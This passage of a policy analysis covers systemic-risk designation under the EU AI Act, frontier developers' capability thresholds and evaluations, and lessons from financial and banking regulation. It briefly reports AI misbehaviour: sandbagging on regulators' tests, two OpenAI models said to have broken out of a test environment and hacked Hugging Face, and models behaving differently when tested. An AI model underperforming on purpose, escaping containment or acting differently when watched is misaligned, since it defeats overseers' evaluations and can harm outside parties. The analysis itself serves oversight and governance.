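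The duties apply from the day the model meets the condition, and they continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the developer. Suppose Heron meets the condition on March 1 and the Commission informs Larkfield on July 1 that it accepts the arguments. Larkfield will have had four months of duties on a model that did not need them. The wait could be longer, because Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. The advantage is that a developer cannot delay the duties by making a weak argument.

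An acceptance is also provisional. Larkfield must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave was seriously incomplete or wrong. This requirement matters most for an exemption based on forecasts, because the finished model may perform better than its developer predicted.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. In these cases the duties start only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision.

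Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the seven criteria that the Commission must take into account:

| Criterion | Examples in the text |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | None |
| Quality or size of the training data | Number of tokens |
| Compute used for training | FLOP, or estimated cost, time or energy |
| Types of input and output | Text, images, biological sequences |
| Benchmarks and evaluations | Autonomy, adaptability, access to tools |
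| Impact on the EU market through reach | Presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| Number of registered end-users | None |

The annex gives no weights for its criteria and no passing score. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of them. The European Commission could therefore designate a small distilled model because of its benchmark results, despite its low compute total. In its answers to questions about AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

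The criteria do not apply to narrow systems. The annex mentions biological sequences, but the power to designate covers only general-purpose models, so a model that worked only on biology would remain outside the class however dangerous it was.

Six months after a model is designated, its developer can ask the Commission for a reassessment. The developer must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives this right only to developers of models designated under Annex XIII, with no equivalent for a model that entered the class through its training compute and has since fallen behind the frontier.

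### Wide use as grounds for designation

Two of the seven criteria concern how many people use a model. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, argue that a widely used model can harm society without being especially capable. A chatbot with a slight political bias may have little effect on any one user but a considerable effect across millions of conversations. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think harms from reach are almost certainly happening already, while experts still disagree about how likely the most serious harms from advanced capabilities are.

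Under one proposal, developers above a certain size would report monthly user numbers, counting people who interact with the model directly. These numbers would be far easier to check than a capability, and harder to dispute.

The legal basis is less secure. Recital 111 treats significant market impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for an equivalent "impact". But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. The developer of a popular model with unremarkable capabilities could argue that the model cannot, by definition, pose such a risk. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to use reach, and the text gives them reasonable support, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

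A threshold of 10,000 business users is also low for a commercial model sold across the EU. Reaching it creates a presumption about market impact, one of seven criteria, but does not put a model into the class. If the Commission treated reaching the threshold as sufficient, the class could include many models that nobody considers advanced.

### Measuring "the most advanced"

Neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII specifies which benchmarks to use or what score is high enough. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts in October 2025 to help with such questions. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggests a way to combine several benchmark results into one score. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

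Models that do well on one broad test tend to do well on others, and the method relies on this pattern. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, finds the weighted combinations of test scores that best capture the differences between models. In earlier research that the study cites, three combinations accounted for 97% of the variation in benchmark performance, so a few numbers can replace a long list of results without losing much information.

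In simplified form, the regulator multiplies each benchmark score (b) by a weight (w) and adds the results:

S = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

It then compares the total with that of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues worked through an example with more than 30 models and four benchmarks covering general knowledge, difficult science questions, mathematics and programming. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference.

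Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The reference model scores 70, 50, 60 and 90, for a total of 66. Heron scores 65, 40, 70 and 85, for a total of 62.5. Heron is better at mathematics, but its total is lower, so it does not have high-impact capabilities by this measure.

A model that scores poorly on individual benchmarks would not need to be tested on the rest, which would save work. The study recommends updating the benchmarks, the reference model and the threshold every six months, with help from an expert group. Some benchmarks might stay private, because the answers to a public test can end up in a model's training data and raise its score.

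The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. If the reference is the best model in the world, hardly any other will match it. If it is GPT-4o, the class soon becomes very large, since later models such as o1-high score far above it. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the enforcement authority to choose the reference on legal, policy and risk grounds. Their method would help the Commission judge models consistently, but the Commission would still have to decide where to draw the line.

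The score also measures general ability, not danger. According to the study, programming benchmarks would be of little use for assessing biological capabilities. The study also states that researchers do not fully understand what the combined scores represent, and that the results may shift as the set of models and benchmarks changes.

A developer could also deliberately make its model underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The study lists measures against this. Commercial pressure also offers some protection, because developers advertise high scores to attract customers, and a much lower score on the regulator's test would raise suspicion. That protection is weaker when a developer sells a model quietly to a few clients.

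### Whether the Commission has designated any model

Article 52 requires the European Commission to ensure that an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models is published, while protecting trade secrets. In May 2026, the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a web page for developers, gave an address for notifications and described the 10^25 threshold as under review. It did not name any model that the Commission had listed, designated or released from the class. The Commission's guidelines explain the procedure but also report no cases.

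These official sources therefore do not confirm any designation, listing or successful challenge under the AI Act. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a developer can notify the Commission and argue its case without a public announcement.

The AI Office appears to have a working view of who is covered. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties. Its author, Mätzler, is a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU. Outsiders cannot check the office's view without a public list. For example, a company that builds a product on someone else's model may not know whether the model carries special duties.

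A designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, is easy to mistake for one under the AI Act. DSA designations depend on the number of users. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was designated on August 31, 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine. The decision concerns the service that people use and does not classify the models behind it.

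### Powers and staff

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, adds that the Commission can interview a company's staff and cut off the company's access to the EU market.

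These powers also affect classification. If Larkfield claims that Heron is mediocre, the AI Office no longer has to rely on Larkfield's benchmark results, because it can run the tests itself. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) notes that on July 20 the Commission adopted detailed rules for such evaluations, including rules on how it gets access to a model.

The AI Office may not have enough people to do this often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official who counted 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole office. The figures of 36 and 38 probably describe the same unit.

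The Commission wants to add 38 people to the office. McNeil describes this expansion as under way, but Soares reports that it still depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The safety team has about one person for each of the 33 publicly known models above 10^25 that Epoch AI has counted. If the number of models reached 306 by the end of 2028, the top of the forecast range mentioned earlier, a team of the same size would have about eight models per person. The workload would be lighter than this ratio suggests, because several versions from one developer can share an assessment. Even so, the AI Office could hardly examine every model closely and also search for others below the threshold.

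A public authority is also limited by the information it receives. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Uuk, summarising New York Times reporting, explains that the case was hard to classify under the Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Commission's authority over what a model does in the laboratory therefore remains uncertain, even though the developer may have to notify the Commission of the model before training begins.

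### The American experience with financial firms

The United States has used designation in finance long enough to judge the results. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up mainly of the heads of federal financial regulators. The council can place a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if trouble at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the council's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it.

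In 2013 and 2014 the council designated four such companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. By October 2018 none of the designations remained.

MetLife challenged its designation in court, and in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), a federal judge rescinded it for three reasons. The council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it skipped this step for MetLife and did not acknowledge the change. It assumed that MetLife's failure would badly damage other firms, but did not estimate their losses. It also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in 2018 under a new administration.

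GE Capital changed its business instead. It sold most of its operations, cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing. The council withdrew the designation in June 2016. This can count as a success for designation, because the company gave up the features that had made it dangerous, though critics could equally call it an escape from regulation.

The council's policy changed between administrations. Its 2019 guidance, under President Trump, required that before designating any company, it try regulating risky activities across the industry and weigh the costs and benefits of designation and the company's likelihood of distress. In 2023, under President Biden, the council removed those requirements, although the statutory test had not changed.

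### Designating models instead of firms

MetLife's case suggests that the Commission should take its own guidelines seriously. The guidelines do not bind developers, but EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow guidelines it has issued or explain why it has not. A designation that cited all seven criteria without showing how they made a model equivalent to the most advanced ones would be open to legal challenge, much as the council's untested assumptions about losses were. A benchmark score like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would give the Commission a definite measure to defend.

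The compute presumption is safer in court, because the developer has to prove its case. It may also be safer politically. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Soares reports. The Commission would invite a similar reaction if it chose to designate an American model. It can more easily defend a threshold that applies to every developer, American or not.

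An AI developer has no close equivalent to GE Capital's way out of designation. An insurer or a lender can become less of a threat by selling divisions, but a developer cannot easily remove an ability from a trained model, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Larkfield would more likely withdraw its designated model and release a smaller one with similar abilities. The Commission would then have to begin the designation process again, because a designation applies to a model and not to the company.

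Regulators also have less time to designate an AI model. MetLife learned in July 2013 that it was under detailed review, the council designated it 17 months later, and the court ruled 15 months after that. MetLife was still much the same company after those 32 months, but an AI model may be obsolete in half that time. The presumption largely avoids this problem because the duties begin before any argument over whether they should apply. Under Annex XIII, they begin only after the Commission finishes its assessment, so for a distilled model that is on the market for a year, the value of designation depends on how quickly a team of about 38 people can complete the assessment.

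## Capability evaluations under developers' safety policies

A developer can test a model before anyone outside the company has access to it, and many of the largest developers have published frontier safety policies that set out what they will do with the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

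The policies began as voluntary promises, but some laws now depend on them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. In the EU, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their policy to the AI Office.

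### From a threshold to a decision

Under a typical policy, the company sets a capability threshold, tests the model, and weighs the results alongside other evidence. Senior staff then decide whether the model has reached the threshold. If they decide it has, the model needs stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

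"Otherwise" here means in a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, help with a weapon counts even if every competitor's model also provides it.

Anthropic's other two thresholds concern AI systems that could carry out catastrophic sabotage and systems that automate or dramatically speed up research. The research threshold could apply to fields such as energy and weapons, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research.

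Nobody can test the weapons thresholds directly, because that would mean asking people to make weapons. Companies instead use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory work, or uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. Staff must then judge how well a high score on the substitute predicts success at making a weapon.

At Anthropic, internal experts put this evidence into a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

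### Who decides at three companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and adds early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

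| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower biological threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Meaningfully helps novices create a known threat | Helps actors with few or moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
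| Who else is told | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff | A safety committee of the board | Government authorities, for some serious unresolved risks |
| Outside veto | None | None | None |

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. But both must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks.

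Anthropic also requires full external review if a model has reached the AI research threshold and the public report leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review at other times. It must approve each reviewer, and reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block a release, and their comments may arrive after the executives have decided.

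At least 200 employees must also receive the full risk report, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. More people therefore see the decision than the formal procedure suggests, but they all work for the company.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since October 2024, Anthropic had also required staff to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If they could not, the stronger safeguards applied.

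In one of the tests, an uplift trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the system card, a report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4, participants with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much, and those who used Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42%, about 1.7 times as much.

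The averages had margins of more than 10 percentage points, and someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a working weapon. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. These include automated filters for dangerous requests about weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower safety level.

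OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's test for a High rating was whether a system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so, but it treated the system as High and added the associated safeguards, including automated monitoring of biological content. The rating applied to the model together with its tools, and a count of training compute would have left out the tools.

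In both cases the company acted before it had proof, which a legal threshold based on demonstrated capability might not have required. But both companies could add the safeguards and still release the product. If reaching the threshold had meant cancelling the release, they would have had a much stronger reason to conclude that they hadn't reached it.

### Mythos and novel weapons

A more recent decision had the opposite outcome. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model, released in two forms on September 1. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available directly only to vetted users. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

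Uncertainty about a threshold was enough to trigger stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 but not for Mythos 5.1. This may be partly because Anthropic rewrote its policy in between. Version 3.4 requires a risk report to discuss whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold, which is a less demanding test than having to show that a model is far enough below it. Still, the decision did not leave the public version, Fable 5.1, unprotected, because it already had safeguards against biological misuse.

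Anthropic published more detailed results for the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, quotes a description of an exercise in which participants spent 16 hours on one of two research problems, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other on rare-earth elements. Of the 16 participants working on bacteriophages, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of the 16 working on rare earths.

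Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for equivalent work with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic described the model as very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at recognising whether an idea was new.

The newer model was almost twice as useful by the estimate of time saved, but was still far from replacing an expert on feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not explained what score would have changed its decision. Without that score, outsiders can check the results but not whether Anthropic drew the right conclusion from them.

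### Tests that find less than a model can do

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the testers did not draw out its best performance. Researchers call this work elicitation, and it includes giving the model suitable tools, letting it reason at length and allowing several attempts.

Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, solves a difficult problem in 20% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will usually record a failure. A user who lets it try ten times has about an 89% chance of getting at least one correct answer, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If the user can recognise the correct answer, Heron is far more useful to them than the test suggested.

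Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy. In an October 2024 entry, the company admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts or write out its reasoning. It thought there was little risk that it had substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun tracking such gaps. The admission is useful evidence because outsiders would have had difficulty discovering the problem themselves.

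Better elicitation reduces this error but cannot remove it, since users may find techniques after release that testers missed. Models may also behave differently when tested.

### Tests that every new model passes

As models improve, they start to pass tests that once separated safe models from dangerous ones. Researchers call such a test saturated. It can still be used to identify a weak model, but it no longer shows how far a strong one exceeds the pass mark.

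In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a set of 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not establish the limit. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on mistakes it had seen the model make, and partly on the general trend in capabilities and information from Anthropic.

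Harder tests would help, but they take time to build. If a threshold concerns work that takes a team of experts a month, trying out a realistic test on people also takes about a month, and a new model may arrive before the test is ready.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty earlier in the year. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research at the time. But it acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. When it released the previous model, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not that model reached the threshold. This was sensible because the duty to report no longer depended on a test whose results had become unclear.

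Mowshowitz says that each new Anthropic model scores somewhat higher than the last, and the company then decides whether the increase is enough to matter. He calls these decisions "a function of vibes". He thinks most of them are good, but doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

As models saturate the tests, these policies move from rules towards standards. Anthropic's policy first required tests specified in advance, but in 2024 the company replaced that requirement with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic said that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. The change probably made individual decisions more accurate, but it also made them harder for outsiders to predict or challenge.

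### Measuring whether research has doubled in speed

Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a number, but applying the threshold still requires much judgement. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also judge the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate that would occur without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

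The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If a company triples its computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined improvement is 3 × 3, or 9 times. At twice the rate, the company makes two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling the productivity of researchers is different, because twice as much research does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

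Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

METR had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, this would mean about a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of an 81-fold one. Nobody can measure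 AI progress precisely enough to be confident of a difference that small.

Even people who knew the evidence well disagreed. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought in early November that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

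On November 9, the system card for Mythos 5.2 stated that the model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic called the assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced in an investor filing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the card assessed one model, while the filing relied on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress.

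There is a good argument for basing the decision on a forecast. By the time benchmark scores confirm that progress has accelerated, the research responsible is finished, and safeguards that depend on confirmation will come too late. But a forecast is harder to check. The filing did not identify the future models or estimate how much they would speed up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers go faster.

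### Vague thresholds and dangers nobody listed

The research threshold is numerical, but most policies rely on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which two careful people can apply differently to the same results. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many reserved the right to act "as appropriate" or said that they "may consider" a pause.

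Some vagueness is unavoidable because nobody knows exactly which test result corresponds to a dangerous level of help. A precise threshold based on a poor test could be worse than a vague one applied by competent people. But vague wording makes enforcement difficult. If California tried to fine Larkfield, Heron's developer, for ignoring a threshold of "significant" help with a weapon, Larkfield could reply that the help was only moderate, and its policy would not settle the dispute.

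A policy can also fail when a model poses a new kind of danger. The companies mostly test for known categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks. A dangerous ability outside the known categories would not reach any threshold, however advanced it was.

### Rewriting a threshold as models approach it

A company that controls its own capability threshold can change it when a model gets close to reaching it. Anthropic has changed several parts of its safety policy shortly before important decisions.

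Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that Anthropic no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk. The argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

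Anthropic revised its threshold for AI research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. The July revision, which took effect on July 8, made clear that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the research threshold, even if AI was making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the revised threshold by July 15.

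The timing does not prove that Anthropic was trying to avoid the threshold. A company is most likely to discover that its wording is unclear when it has to apply it to a real case, and Anthropic acknowledged that this threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". It also declared the threshold met four months later, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had rewritten the threshold to avoid meeting it. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new wording for both the research and the novel weapons thresholds since the previous report. A reader comparing the two reports therefore has to separate changes in the models from changes in the thresholds.

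Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argued that outsiders cannot easily tell such weakening from honest revision without a record that gives reasons. A public record of changes helps them tell the two apart, and Anthropic publishes one, along with marked-up copies of many revisions.

### Commercial pressure

Deciding that a model has reached a threshold can delay a product, add to its costs or make it less useful to customers. The people who decide are usually also responsible for the company's revenue. This pressure is hard to observe because its only effect could be a slightly more generous reading of ambiguous results. Banks face a similar temptation when they use internal models to calculate how much capital they need.

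Competition between developers adds to the pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier.

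This argument has some force, since the public is exposed to the most dangerous model on the market and not only to Anthropic's. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 framework also let it relax its requirements if another company released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in a few situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a model that has reached the AI research threshold, but cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

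There is also evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine what developers do. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The pause is costly, so it is better evidence than the statement. But Anthropic's safety policy leaves most such decisions to the company's discretion, and another chief executive could choose differently under the same rules.

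### How independent studies score the policies

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve policies on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company adopted every best practice |
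|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. Companies could close much of it without any new science, because other industries already know how to appoint a risk officer or organise an internal audit. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Risk analysis is harder to improve, since even the best available practices would score only 39%.

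The scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests. The scoring also involves judgement, and practices from nuclear power may be too demanding a standard for a much younger industry. Anthropic's 34% applies to its policy before the 2026 rewrite.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, assesses a wider range of company practices in its AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators. In the July 2025 edition, its reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The two studies use different methods, but both rank Anthropic first and find that even the leading companies fall well short of good practice.

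### The case for relying on developers

Developers know how they trained a model, can test versions without safeguards and employ many of the people who understand the results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends California's approach, which lets companies design their own risk management but gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. If a regulator wrote detailed tests into law, models would probably score near the maximum on them before the regulator could amend them.

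The Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent decisions also show that a developer can apply a precaution the day its staff suspect one is needed, without the formal assessment that the European Commission needs to designate a model.

These advantages do not depend on the developer making the final decision, and outsiders now do some of the testing. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, and the model's system card also covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic and METR reached similar conclusions about Mythos 5.1, which makes the company's judgement more credible.

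How much weight an outside evaluation deserves depends on its terms. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, which avoids one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary before METR approved the final text. For a review of a different part of the August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, reviewers who know that a company can block publication may be more cautious from the start.

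*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for outside assessments. At the lowest level, which it describes as the best that current practice offers, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, they would see more private information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could increasingly detect or rule out deception at the two highest levels, but these are not yet feasible.

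Amodei reports that outside evaluators have since begun work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees, and he wants legislation to require such arrangements. Embedded evaluators could watch staff weigh ambiguous results, which published test scores do not show, but they still could not overrule the company's decision. Anthropic's own policy recommends that third parties eventually determine which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough.

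## Evidence from banking on size thresholds and self-measured risk

Compute thresholds and developers' own capability tests are too new for anyone to have measured how well they work, but bank regulators have used close equivalents for much longer. US law puts extra duties on banks above certain sizes, and international rules let large banks use their own estimates of risk to calculate how much capital they need. Economists can compare these thresholds and estimates with the banks' later behavior and losses.

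### Banks just below a threshold

If a duty begins at a fixed size, some firms that would have grown slightly past it will stay below it. Economists call the resulting excess of firms just under the threshold "bunching."

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law under which the US council designated MetLife, set thresholds for banks at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets. Above $10 billion, a bank had to set up a risk committee and run annual stress tests, which simulate how it would cope with a crisis. It also had to report to a new consumer protection agency and accept a cap on the fees it charged shops for debit card payments. Above $50 billion, it faced further capital and liquidity requirements and had to plan each year for its own orderly failure.

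Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, looked for bunching just below regulatory size thresholds in about 40,000 quarterly observations of US banks from 2001 to 2019. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, there were 1.09 banks with assets of $10–11 billion for every bank with $9–10 billion. Afterwards there were 0.42. They found no such gap at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain the change.

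The pattern also appears among much smaller banks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022) describes banks bunching below $250 million, the size at which they faced stricter evaluation under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law on lending to local communities.

### What bunching reveals about costs

Alvero and colleagues treat the duties above a threshold as a tax on profits. A bank that would naturally be slightly too large can either pay the tax or shrink and give up some profit. The largest bank that still finds it worthwhile to shrink reveals the size of the tax:

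t = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

Here t is the tax as a share of profits, and d is the natural logarithm of that bank's natural size divided by the threshold. If the bank would naturally have had $10.98 billion in assets and the threshold is $10 billion, d is about 0.093 and t is about 0.41%, which was their estimate for that threshold. The additional cost at $50 billion was 0.11%.

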